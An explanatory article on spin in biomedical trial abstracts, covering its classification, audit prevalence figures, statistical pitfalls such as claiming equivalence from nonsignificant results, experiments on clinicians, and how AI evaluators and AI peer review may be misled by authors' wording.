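# Spin in biomedical abstracts and what it implies for AI evaluators

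## Clinical trials, abstracts and AI evaluators

In medical research, spin is reporting that makes a study's results look more favourable than the data support, whether or not the authors intend it. Researchers have looked for it mainly in clinical trials. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017), a systematic review, covers 35 investigations of spin, 23 of which dealt with trials. Most of the 35 examined the abstract, the summary at the start of an article, which many doctors read instead of the rest.

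Language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, now process the same abstracts and articles. People use these models to summarise trials, grade research and write peer reviews, the expert reports that journals and conferences consult before accepting a paper. An AI evaluator is a language model used to rate, compare or review texts or the work they describe. Spin may mislead AI evaluators as it misleads doctors.

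### Randomised trials and their outcomes

A randomised controlled trial tests a treatment by randomly assigning patients to groups, called arms. One arm takes the new treatment and another takes a comparator, which may be a placebo or the treatment in common use. On average, random assignment makes the arms alike in age, severity of disease and every other respect, including those nobody measured, so a later difference between them comes from either the treatment or chance. If doctors simply compared patients on a new drug with patients on an old one, a difference might also arise because healthier patients got the new drug.

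*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints the abstract of a 2002 breast cancer trial, replacing the drug names with "treatment A" and "comparator B". The trial's 400 patients were postmenopausal women whose advanced cancer had progressed despite earlier hormone treatment.

Investigators in such a trial can measure many outcomes, such as how long the cancer takes to grow, how many tumours shrink, how long the shrinkage lasts, how many women die, and what side effects they suffer. The primary outcome is the one they agree in advance to judge the trial by, and they usually plan for enough patients to have a good chance of detecting a worthwhile difference in it. In the breast cancer trial, the primary outcome was time to progression, and the secondary outcomes included the share of patients whose tumours responded, how long those responses lasted, and tolerability.

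Naming the primary outcome beforehand matters because each additional comparison raises the probability of a false positive. If a treatment has no effect, a single comparison has a 5% probability of crossing the usual threshold for significance. With twenty independent comparisons, the probability that at least one crosses it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Investigators who picked their main outcome after seeing the data could therefore often report a significant result for a treatment that does nothing.

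Subgroups raise the same difficulty. An investigator can split the patients by age, sex, type of tumour or hospital, and each split adds comparisons with fewer patients. Groups that form after the trial begins cause a worse problem. In the breast cancer trial, 17.5% of the women in each arm responded to treatment, and their median response lasted 19.0 months on treatment A and 10.8 months on comparator B. But the drugs helped determine which women responded, so the roughly 70 responders are no longer two groups that differ only by chance and treatment. The difference in how long their responses lasted is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

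### P-values, confidence intervals and non-inferiority

The breast cancer trial found a hazard ratio of 0.92 for time to progression (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14, p = 0.43). This is the rate of progression on treatment A divided by the rate on comparator B, among women whose disease has not yet progressed. A ratio of 1 would mean the rates were equal, so 0.92 means the rate was 8% lower on treatment A.

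The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatments do not really differ. Here that probability is 43%, so the result is unremarkable. A result is nonsignificant if its p-value is above a threshold, which is 0.05 in most trials. A nonsignificant result does not show that there is no effect. A p-value of 0.43 also does not mean that the treatments have a 43% probability of being equal, because the calculation assumes that they are.

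A confidence interval gives more information. If investigators ran the same trial many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true hazard ratio. Loosely, the interval covers the effects that fit the data reasonably well. In this trial, those effects range from a 26% lower rate of progression on treatment A to a 14% higher rate. Because the interval includes 1, the p-value is above 0.05.

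The abstract also gives the median time to progression, which was 5.4 months on treatment A and 3.4 months on comparator B. The two arms hardly differed over the whole follow-up period, as measured by the hazard ratio. The median shows only when half the patients in each arm had progressed, so a reader who relied on it alone would see a two-month gain and miss how similar the arms were overall.

The conclusions that a nonsignificant result supports depend on the trial's design. Most trials aim to show superiority. The investigators start from the hypothesis that the hazard ratio is 1 and hope the data will rule it out. A non-inferiority trial aims to show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a tolerable amount. Doctors might accept a slightly less effective treatment if it has milder side effects or costs less. The investigators set the largest tolerable loss of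 effectiveness in advance as a margin, for example a hazard ratio of 1.25, and can claim non-inferiority only if the entire confidence interval lies below that margin.

An interval ending at 1.14 would pass with a margin of 1.25 but fail with a margin of 1.10. Someone who chose the margin after seeing the result could make any trial pass, so when the margin was chosen matters as much as its value. The abstract of the breast cancer trial mentions no margin, yet it states that treatment A "was as effective as" comparator B and concludes that it was "at least as effective". A smaller trial with the same hazard ratio might have had an interval from 0.50 to 1.70. That result would also be nonsignificant, but it would be compatible with a 70% higher rate of progression, so the absence of a significant difference cannot by itself support a claim of equality. This mistake is frequent. Chiu and colleagues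 list seven investigations of trials with nonsignificant results in which the most common form of spin was to present two treatments as equally good when the trial had set out to show that one was better.

### What an abstract contains

A trial abstract compresses all this into a few hundred words, usually under fixed headings. The breast cancer trial's abstract gives the purpose, the patients and methods, the results, and a two-sentence conclusion. The authors choose which numbers to include and write the conclusion, the part a hurried reader is most likely to remember.

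A second version of the same abstract, which researchers rewrote to remove the spin, shows how much room that leaves. It keeps the hazard ratio, confidence interval and p-value for time to progression. It adds the secondary outcome of time to treatment failure (p = 0.69) and the share of patients who had died (35.4% on treatment A, 33.5% on comparator B). The conclusion changes from "at least as effective" to "not more effective".

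Many clinicians read only the abstract. Journals often charge for the full article while the abstract is free, and a doctor between appointments has a few minutes at most. Yun and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which the odds favoured reading the abstract over the full paper by a factor of 2.4, and a 2001 study that found abstracts alone can change most clinicians' decisions about care. Both studies are old, and reading habits may have changed since, but clinicians still face paywalls and a shortage of time.

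Abstracts also help determine which articles get read in full. Researchers conducting a systematic review, a study that collects all the trials on one question, first screen titles and abstracts, often many thousands of them, to decide which articles to retrieve. The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* describes this screening as the slowest part of the work and a prime candidate for automation. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, a leading producer of systematic reviews, told the magazine that the present way of working is "not sustainable going forward".

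### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run it over a very large collection of text that includes web pages, books and scientific articles. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, and the training procedure changes the adjustable numbers slightly to reduce it. For example, if the text reads "treatment A was as" and the next word is "effective", the error is 0.69 if the network gave that word a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave it a probability of 0.9.

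This procedure doesn't check whether the sentence is true. A network that processes many trial abstracts gets better at predicting how authors word a conclusion after a given set of results, and it receives the same credit for predicting a spun conclusion as a sound one.

After pretraining, the language model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then on people's choices between two answers to the same request. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give every answer a score, r. In the standard formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 for A means people choose it about 88% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that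 the reward model scores highly. Some developers replace many of the human comparisons with comparisons made by another language model following written instructions. Developers also train recent models extensively on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming.

Training on preferences makes a model more useful, but it rewards whatever the judges like. Someone comparing two summaries of a trial may not have the trial's data, and may prefer the clearer or more confident summary.

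### Models as evaluators

The simplest task for an AI evaluator is to score a single text. Yun and colleagues gave models one abstract at a time and asked, among other things, "do you think treatment A would be beneficial to patients?", to be answered on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

Other evaluators choose between two texts. King and Worthington (2026) compared AI-written reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. In blind comparisons, an AI judge and a group of former journal editors both preferred the AI-written reviews in the large majority of cases, as Dolan (2026) reported in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*. The computational biologist Heng Li (2026) is unconvinced in *Is AI review better than human review?* ChatGPT judged reviews written by another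 model, Claude Opus, and Li cites criticism that such models think alike. He adds that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or a reviewer would.

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 AI models write full peer reviews of 898 papers from two machine learning conferences. Each review consisted of a summary, a list of strengths and weaknesses, an overall rating and a score for the model's own confidence, much as the forms for human reviewers require.

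AI reviews can be good. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On a measure combining the three, a reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. However, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their points, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. One model's error is therefore more likely to recur in another, so a panel of models offers less protection against errors than a panel of people.

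### Where AI evaluators are in use

The largest deployment of AI peer review so far was at AAAI-26, a major artificial intelligence conference that reviewed papers from August to November 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, the organisers' account (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), reports that each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review, at a cost of less than a dollar per paper. The system read each paper as a PDF and examined its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, critiqued the draft and revised it. The AI review gave no score or recommendation, and it supplemented at least two human reviews.

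In a voluntary survey, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among reviewers and the senior members who oversaw them, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. At a conference of this size, that is still many judgements. AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference, again without ratings and with people making every decision. Reviewers will now see the AI review only after submitting their own.

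NeurIPS, another large conference in the field, planned an experiment for 2026. It would randomly assign consenting reviewers, paper by paper, to work without a language model, to use one freely, or to use one with structured guidance. Area chairs would then assess the reviews without knowing which condition applied.

The newsletter Scalene (2025) describes a November 2025 editorial in the medical journal *NEJM AI*, which set out a process that combines human and AI review and handles selected papers within seven days. The American drug regulator, the FDA, introduced a language model called Elsa in June 2025 and uses it to speed up reviews of clinical protocols and scientific evaluations. Elsa summarises documents and does not score them, though a summary also involves choosing what to put first.

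Much of the use of AI in peer review is informal. Li and colleagues cite a *Nature* survey in which more than half of researchers reported using AI tools during peer review, often against the rules. For 2026, the machine learning conference ICML had one policy that banned language models in reviewing and another that permitted limited help. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Shah, Gorman and Kamath, 2026) reports that the organisers rejected 497 papers because reviewers connected with those papers had broken the rules they had agreed to.

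### The authors' account as evidence

An evaluator that works from a report usually has little besides the authors' account of the result. The AAAI-26 system could test an equation or look up a rival method. Kim and colleagues also gave their AI reviewers the supplementary files and code that authors had submitted. Neither arrangement helps much when a trial report plays down its primary outcome. To detect this, a reader needs the trial's protocol or its registration, which is the public, dated record of its planned outcomes. Sometimes the reader also needs the patient data. A model that receives only the abstract cannot compare the conclusion with the full tables either.

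An AI evaluator can err as human readers do, because both work under the same limits. It also learned much of what it knows about trials from text in which authors describe their own results. The two abstracts of the breast cancer trial both give a hazard ratio of 0.92, the same confidence interval and the same p-value for the primary outcome. An evaluator that relied on those figures would rate the benefit of treatment A about equally from either abstract, perhaps adjusting slightly for the extra outcomes in the second, whereas one that relied on the authors' wording would rate it higher from the first.

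## What counts as spin and how often audits find it

In 2010 the epidemiologist Isabelle Boutron and three colleagues published the first systematic audit of spin in trial reports. They defined spin as presenting the experimental treatment as beneficial despite a nonsignificant primary outcome, or drawing attention away from nonsignificant results, whatever the motive. Boutron and Ravaud (2018), in *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature*, consider it almost impossible to tell whether authors misunderstood the statistics, copied the habits of their field, acted unconsciously or set out to mislead. Occasionally there is clear evidence of intent. Chiu and colleagues describe an investigation of company documents on the drug gabapentin, one of which was an email asking how to make an unfavourable comparison "sound better than it looks on the graphs".

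The 2010 definition applies only to trials with nonsignificant results. Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues use a broader one in *A new classification of spin in systematic reviews and meta-analyses was developed* (2016). Their definition covers any report that overstates a treatment's benefits or understates its harms. They deliberately excluded reports that understate a benefit, as earlier audits had done. In this literature, spin therefore always favours the new treatment, and an overly pessimistic abstract counts as free of spin.

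### Three groups of spin

Yavchitz and colleagues developed a classification of spin for systematic reviews by collecting candidate types from earlier research, guidelines and published criticism, then revising the list in discussion among themselves. The final list has 39 types, 21 of which can appear in an abstract or title. Two thirds of the 39 can also occur in other kinds of study. They sorted these types into misleading reporting, misleading interpretation and inappropriate extrapolation. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* (Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues, 2015) had already used nearly the same groups for studies that test a treatment without random assignment.

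Misleading reporting leaves out or distorts what the researchers did or found. The abstract of one study of internet therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder listed the symptoms that improved but omitted quality of life, which had not. An abstract may also omit side effects, a wide confidence interval, the number of patients behind the main result, a conflict of interest, or the fact that a difference favoured the comparator. Lazarus and colleagues add misdescribing the design (one abstract called a retrospective study prospective), ignoring limitations and citing only the studies that agree. They also include linguistic spin, such as "excellent results" and, where the p-value was 0.12, "a tendency towards lower all-cause mortality". Outcome switching, in which authors report a different primary outcome from the one they planned, is also misleading reporting.

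Misleading interpretation means drawing a conclusion that the results don't support, even if they are reported in full. Authors may claim that a treatment works, or that it equals its comparator, because of a nonsignificant result. They may also claim that it is safe because a difference in harms was nonsignificant. Yavchitz and colleagues cite a review which concluded that albumin, a blood protein infused into seriously ill patients, "is a safe treatment". The estimated risk of death was 11% higher with albumin, with a confidence interval from 5% lower to 28% higher. For patients with burns, the estimate was 76% higher.

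Other types in this group overstate the size of an effect or the evidence that the treatment caused it. One study in Lazarus and colleagues' sample reported a "significantly greater" improvement in schizophrenia after a change of drug, but the difference was 0.29 points on a scale from 0 to 7. Authors can also stress a relative effect when the absolute one is tiny. For example, they can say that a drug halves a risk when it lowers it from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. Causal language counts as spin in studies without random assignment. In one such study, ten patients with an eye infection took an antiviral drug, and the abstract stated that treatment "resulted in complete resolution". In reviews, it is also spin to claim a benefit when the included trials have a high risk of bias. Yavchitz and colleagues also include misleading titles and unsupported recommendations for clinical practice in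 this group.

Inappropriate extrapolation applies a result beyond what the study covered. The most obvious form is generalising to other patients or settings. Authors may also credit one drug with a result that belongs to a whole class of drugs, or draw conclusions about a disease from a surrogate outcome, such as a blood test. Lazarus and colleagues quote a study of an intervention for colorectal cancer whose abstract suggested an impact on "other cancers or chronic diseases".

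The boundaries between the groups are partly arbitrary. Lazarus and colleagues count unsupported recommendations as extrapolation, and Boutron and Ravaud put persuasive language in its own category. Counts of a single type of spin are therefore easier to compare across audits than counts of a group.

Yavchitz and colleagues asked members of Cochrane to sort the 21 types of spin in abstracts by how likely each was to distort a reader's interpretation, on a scale from −3 to +3. The 122 members whose answers they used ranked unsupported recommendations for practice as most likely to do so, with a mean score of 1.83, followed by misleading titles and selective reporting of benefits. Only 26% of those invited took part, and they judged descriptions of spin rather than real abstracts. The ranking therefore reflects what experts expect to mislead readers, and experiments on readers can test those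 expectations.

### The breast cancer abstract

The abstract with the masked drug names comes from Osborne, Pippen and colleagues (2002), *Double-blind, randomized trial comparing the efficacy and tolerability of fulvestrant versus anastrozole*. Treatment A is fulvestrant and comparator B is anastrozole. The investigators designed the trial to show superiority, but the difference in time to progression, the primary outcome, was not significant (hazard ratio 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14). The table below classifies passages in the spun version by the types above and shows what happened to each in the neutral version that Yun and colleagues print beside it.

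| Passage in the spun version | Type of spin | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| A "was as effective as" B in time to progression | Interpretation: equivalence from a nonsignificant result | "was not more effective than" |
| Clinical benefit in 42.2% on A and 36.1% on B (p = 0.26) | Reporting: emphasis on a favourable outcome missing from the abstract's own list of outcomes | Removed |
| No mention of time to treatment failure or deaths | Reporting: selective omission | Both added |
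| Median response of 19.0 months on A and 10.8 on B, among responders | Reporting: emphasis on a subgroup that formed after treatment began | Removed; a comparison using all patients stays |
| "Both treatments were well tolerated", without figures | Reporting: possible lack of focus on harm | Kept |
| "at least as effective" | Interpretation: equivalence, with a hint of superiority | "not more effective" |
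| "efficacy end points slightly favoring treatment A" | Reporting: linguistic spin | Removed |
| A "represents an additional treatment option" | Interpretation: implied recommendation for practice | Removed |

The omissions make the conclusion look better supported. "Efficacy end points slightly favoring treatment A" fairly describes most figures in the spun abstract, although equal shares of patients responded to the two drugs. It fits the fuller results less well, where time to treatment failure had a hazard ratio of 0.96 (0.77 to 1.19) and the share of women who had died was slightly higher on treatment A. None of these differences is strong evidence for either drug, but few authors would report them and still write that the outcomes favoured treatment A.

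The abstract contains no inappropriate extrapolation, because its conclusion keeps to patients like those in the trial.

Two entries in the table are debatable. Whether "well tolerated" is spin depends on the side effects, which neither version reports. Lazarus and colleagues classified the same phrase as spin in a study where 45 of 116 patients had adverse events and 13 stopped treatment because of them. "An additional treatment option" is milder than advice to prescribe the drug, and some auditors would not count it as spin.

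### Grading a conclusion

Boutron's 2010 audit also introduced a scale for the level of spin in a conclusion. Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019), in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, applied it to cardiology:

- **High:** the conclusion does not acknowledge the nonsignificant primary outcome, expresses no uncertainty and does not call for further trials.
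- **Moderate:** it does not acknowledge the primary outcome, but it expresses some uncertainty or calls for further trials.
- **Low:** it acknowledges the nonsignificant primary outcome, or it both expresses uncertainty and calls for further trials.

The breast cancer abstract's conclusion rates high on this scale. It omits the fact that the primary outcome was nonsignificant, and "slightly" describes the size of the supposed advantage, not doubt about whether it exists. Adding "further trials are needed" would have lowered the grade to moderate, but "at least as effective" would still have been wrong. The scale thus measures the caveats in a conclusion more than how far the conclusion departs from the results.

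### How an audit works

Most audits follow the same pattern as the one by Khan and colleagues, who searched a medical database for cardiovascular trials published in six leading journals from 2015 to 2017. They narrowed 2,473 records to 93 trials with two parallel groups and a clearly identified, nonsignificant primary outcome. Two researchers independently checked each report's title, abstract and main text for listed types of spin. They discussed their disagreements, and a third researcher decided any they could not settle.

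Auditors often report how well the two readers agreed before discussion, using Cohen's kappa. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology Randomized Controlled Trials* (Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.67 for 66 trials. If each reader called about half the abstracts spun, chance agreement would be 50%, and the readers would have agreed on about 84% of the abstracts and disagreed on roughly 11 of the 66. In the cardiology audit, kappa was 0.73 for conclusions in abstracts and 0.64 for results sections, where an auditor has to judge emphasis.

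### What the audits found

Boutron's team examined 72 trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes, all added to PubMed in December 2006, and found spin in the conclusions of about 60% of the abstracts. Chiu and colleagues later collected five measurements for superiority trials of this kind, with a median of 60.5% of abstracts containing spin (range 40.0% to 68.1%). They had only two measurements for superiority trials not selected for nonsignificant results, with a median of 16.3%. The often-repeated figure of 60% therefore applies to trials that missed their primary outcome, and most trial abstracts may well contain no spin.

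More recent audits cover other specialties and types of study. Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, examined trials in multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, with both significant and nonsignificant results. *Assessment of “Spin” in the abstracts of systematic reviews* (2026) covers reviews in surgery of the arm and hand. *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* (2026) covers small hip and knee replacement studies that test whether a full trial is feasible. An audit of trials of robotic interventions in physiotherapy found spin in 97% of the abstracts (*Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin*, 2026).

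| Audit | Reports examined | With spin | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarus and colleagues | 128 non-randomised studies | 107 (84%) | Causal language (68) |
| Khan and colleagues | 93 nonsignificant cardiology trials | 53 (57%) | Conclusion mentions only effectiveness (17) |
| Hamdan and colleagues | 66 nonsignificant allergy and immunology trials | 35 (53%) | Emphasis on significant secondary outcomes |
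| Singstock and colleagues | 71 myeloma trials, any result | 25 (35%) | Optimistic language (20) |
| *Assessment of “Spin”* | 54 systematic reviews | 28 (52%) | Benefit claimed despite reporting bias (27) |
| *Spin reporting is common* | 147 pilot and feasibility trials | 130 (88%) | Effectiveness stressed over feasibility (120) |
| *Ninety‐Seven Percent* | 160 robotic physiotherapy trials | 97% | Adverse events not mentioned (144) |

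All the figures refer to abstracts except those for the myeloma and pilot trials, where the auditors counted spin anywhere in the report.

The rates differ largely because the auditors counted different things. The physiotherapy figure is so high partly because that audit counted any abstract that did not mention adverse events as having spin. In the pilot trials, the criterion closest to Boutron's was presenting a nonsignificant or unfeasible result as a success, and only 40 of 147 reports (27%) did this. Lazarus and colleagues counted words such as "effective" and "improve" as causal language, but a report of a randomised trial may use these words legitimately if the results support them. Their 84% therefore does not show that non-randomised studies generally have more spin than trials.

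Spin rates are more consistent among trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes: about 60% in Boutron's audit, 57% in cardiology, 53% in allergy and immunology, and 64% (14 of 22) in myeloma. The specialties and journals differ too much to establish a trend, but these figures don't suggest that spin has become rarer since 2010.

Severity varies more across audits. In cardiology, 30 abstract conclusions had low spin, 6 moderate and 5 high. In the audits that Chiu and colleagues collected, 141 of 474 abstracts (30%) of trials with nonsignificant results had high spin in their conclusions. The six cardiology journals are among the most selective in medicine, which may explain some of the gap. Lazarus and colleagues rated spin as high in 48% of the conclusions they examined, but their scale is based only on whether conclusions express uncertainty and call for further trials.

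Studies of medical AI also contain spin. Yuan and Tan, in *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, examined 423 studies from 2023 of computational models for tasks such as diagnosis and prognosis. In 56% of them, the abstract's conclusion focused selectively on significant results. The main text of 71% contained strong statements such as "clearly shows", and 24% recommended clinical use without testing the model on data from outside the group used to develop it (external validation). These figures are weaker evidence than those for trials because one person collected most of the data and a second checked only the uncertain cases. Yuan and Tan also reported that 48% of abstracts used qualifiers that suggested stronger findings than warranted, but their examples included "might", which usually weakens a claim, as well as "very".

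### Industry funding

Chiu and colleagues combined seven investigations, covering 1,110 studies, and found a risk ratio of 1.08 for spin in industry-funded studies compared with the rest (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.34). They conclude that industry-funded studies were no more likely to have spin. That conclusion is too strong, because the interval is compatible with a risk anywhere from 13% lower to 34% higher, so a moderate effect of funding remains possible.

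Later audits found similar results or results slightly in industry's favour. Khan and colleagues found no significant association between funding and the level of spin. In allergy and immunology, 13 of 27 industry-funded trials had spin, compared with 16 of 30 publicly funded ones. The difference was large in myeloma, where 14 of 54 trials with full or partial industry funding had spin, compared with 8 of 12 with nonprofit funding.

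The myeloma comparison is misleading on its own, because 81% of the trials funded only by industry met their primary outcome and only 42% of the nonprofit trials did. Authors whose trial succeeded have less reason to spin it. After adjusting for this and three other features of the trials, Singstock and colleagues found no significant association between funding and spin. Trials that met their primary outcome still had much lower odds of spin (odds ratio 0.15, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.70). Both findings are imprecise because the analysis included only 25 spun reports. However, a nonsignificant primary outcome is the one factor that Chiu and colleagues also found to be associated with spin in several investigations. For a reader deciding which abstracts to distrust, the primary result would be more informative than the sponsor.

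### Weaknesses of the method

Auditors have to judge what a fair report would have looked like. When they disagree, they settle on one answer through discussion or a third reader, but that answer may still be wrong. Auditors who know a trial's sponsor may also judge the trial more harshly. Of the 34 investigations of published or company reports in the review by Chiu and colleagues, only two concealed details such as the authors, funding source or journal from the people extracting the data. Twenty-three used a form the investigators devised themselves, and only 11 had piloted their form or tested its reliability.

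Definitions of spin also vary. Twenty of the 35 investigations defined it as reporting that distorts the interpretation of results, and nine as a mismatch between results and conclusions. The others looked for unjustified causal claims or excessive extrapolation. The definition can change how much spin an audit finds in the same trials. Singstock and colleagues found spin in 35% of the myeloma trials they examined but judged that the conclusion agreed with the primary result in 89%. If they had counted only conclusions that contradicted the primary result, they would have found spin in about 11%.

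A coder can also mark a sound claim as spin. When a superiority trial has a nonsignificant result, authors who call the treatments comparable may be right. In *Some superiority trials with nonsignificant results published in high impact factor journals*, Rajendrabose, Collet and colleagues (2024) found that some of these trials correspond to non-inferiority.

Most audits cover only trials with nonsignificant results, which makes coding easier because a claim of benefit then conflicts with a clear result. These audits miss spin in successful trials, such as the nine of 46 myeloma trials that met their primary outcome and still had spin. Boutron and Ravaud describe a review of 51 trials of complex interventions, such as programmes of care for older people, in which the effects were statistically significant but small. About half the reports showed no caution in interpreting them. One had a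 risk ratio of 0.95, a 5% reduction, and its conclusion was that such programmes "can help elderly people to live safely and independently".

### Reading a nonsignificant result as no effect

Authors can also err in the other direction by reporting that a treatment does not work when the trial was inconclusive. In *A review of high impact journals found that misinterpretation … was common*, Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022) examined 50 superiority trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes in four leading medical journals. In 28 abstracts, the trial authors concluded that the treatments did not differ. In another 19, they stressed the lack of statistical significance, which is correct but uninformative. They favoured one treatment in two abstracts and acknowledged uncertainty in one. Forty-eight of the 50 abstracts reported a confidence interval, but only one conclusion took account of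 the values inside it.

Hemming and colleagues illustrate the error with ORBITA, a trial that compared a procedure to widen narrowed heart arteries with a placebo procedure in 230 patients with angina (chest pain caused by the narrowing). Patients who had the real procedure exercised for 16.6 seconds longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9 seconds less to 42.0 seconds more. The investigators had planned the trial to detect a gain of 30 seconds, which lies well inside that interval. The abstract nevertheless concluded that the procedure "did not increase exercise time by more than the effect of a placebo". An accurate conclusion would have been that a worthwhile gain remained possible.

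Some of the 28 authors may have meant "did not improve" as shorthand for "did not significantly improve", but a hurried reader will still take it literally.

In both this error and unjustified claims of equivalence, authors treat a nonsignificant difference as proof that two treatments are equal. If the comparator is an established drug, equality makes the new drug look good, and auditors count the claim as spin. If the comparator is a placebo, equality makes the new treatment look useless, and the claim is not spin under the usual definitions. An evaluator that learned only to distrust favourable conclusions would therefore catch the mistake only when the comparator is an established drug.

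The neutral version of the breast cancer abstract has this problem because it concludes that treatment A "was not more effective than comparator B". On a logarithmic scale, where confidence intervals for hazard ratios are symmetrical, the estimate of 0.92 lies halfway between 0.85 and 1.00. The data therefore fit a true hazard ratio of 0.85, a 15% lower rate of progression on treatment A, about as well as they fit no difference. They are also compatible with a rate 26% lower. An accurate conclusion would be that the trial did not show that treatment A was more effective. A more useful one would add that the results allow for a moderate advantage or a small disadvantage.

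Fulvestrant later outperformed anastrozole in a different setting. The ASCO Post's *Phase III Trial Shows Improved Progression-Free Survival With Fulvestrant vs Anastrozole* describes a trial of 462 women who had not previously received hormone therapy. Each fulvestrant dose was 500 mg, twice that used in the 2002 trial. Because the dose and the patients differed, the later result does not justify the earlier claim of "at least as effective". It does show the risk of treating "not more effective" as a settled fact about the drug.

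The neutral wording also affects how to interpret experiments that use this abstract and others like it. Researchers calculate the spin effect by subtracting the ratings of neutral versions from those of spun versions. If a neutral conclusion is too negative, its understatement accounts for part of the difference, and a perfectly careful reader who saw only the two conclusions would place the truth somewhere between them.

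## Experiments on readers of spun abstracts

Audits show how often abstracts contain spin, but not whether it changes what readers believe. To test that, researchers take a spun text, write a neutral version and randomly assign each reader to one of the two. As in a drug trial, the groups then differ only by chance and by the text they read.

### The SPIIN trial

*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron, Altman and colleagues, 2014) describes a randomised trial called SPIIN, the earliest such experiment that Chiu and colleagues found. The researchers took 30 abstracts of published cancer trials, all with a nonsignificant primary outcome and spin in the conclusion, and rewrote each one without the spin. They recruited 300 clinicians with research experience, who had written trial reports, worked as trial investigators or reviewed French national grants. Each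 clinician read one abstract without knowing what the experiment was testing; 150 read an original and 150 read a rewritten version. Each text therefore had about five readers, which is enough to estimate an average effect but too few to tell which abstracts misled most.

The main question, which Yun and colleagues later put to language models with the same abstracts, was whether "treatment A would be beneficial to patients". The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the mean scores for all five questions:

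| Question (0 to 10) | Spun | Neutral | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the treatment | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Rigour of the methods | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 | 0.034 |
| Importance of the study | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 | 0.18 |
| Interest in reading the full article | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.77 | 0.029 |
| Interest in another trial of the treatment | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.64 | 0.061 |

Spin raised perceived benefit by 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), which is consistent with anything from a trivial effect to a fairly large one. Mean ratings were well below 5 both with and without spin, so the typical reader doubted the treatment in either case.

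The effect was about 0.24 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of a spun abstract would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of a neutral one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if spin had no effect.

On average, the clinicians rated the trials as less rigorous but had a higher opinion of the drugs when the abstract had spin. Spin in these abstracts included failing to identify the primary outcome and reporting its result incompletely, which may have made the methods look careless.

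The published abstract of SPIIN gives the confidence interval for the finding on rigour as −1.13 to 0.05, and Chiu and colleagues repeat it. The upper limit is almost certainly missing a minus sign, because an interval that includes zero does not fit a p-value of 0.034, and the estimate of −0.59 lies exactly halfway between −1.13 and −0.05. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* reverses the result, reporting that spin made the methods seem more rigorous.

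### Later trials with published abstracts

In SPIIN, the spun and neutral versions could differ in every part of the abstract. *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians* (Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues, 2017) varied only the conclusion. The researchers chose five abstracts of psychiatry trials whose conclusions overstated the results. If an abstract left out the primary outcomes or their results, the researchers added the missing information to both versions. They randomly assigned Japanese primary care physicians to read abstracts with either the original or a rewritten conclusion, and analysed 567 responses.

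Physicians rated the treatment's benefit at 4.10 on average with the overstated conclusion and 4.18 with the neutral one. The spin effect was −0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.28, so an increase of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely in these conditions. The physicians also rated the overstated conclusions 0.97 points less valid (0.59 to 1.36). Most said they had relied mainly on the results section, and about 15% on the conclusion.

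However, the overstatements were mild. Two of the five original conclusions stated that the treatment had not improved the main symptoms. One of these reported "strong evidence" that an exercise programme did not relieve hot flushes, then added that it might slightly improve sleep and mood. A physician who believed this conclusion would still have learned that the trial had failed on its primary outcomes.

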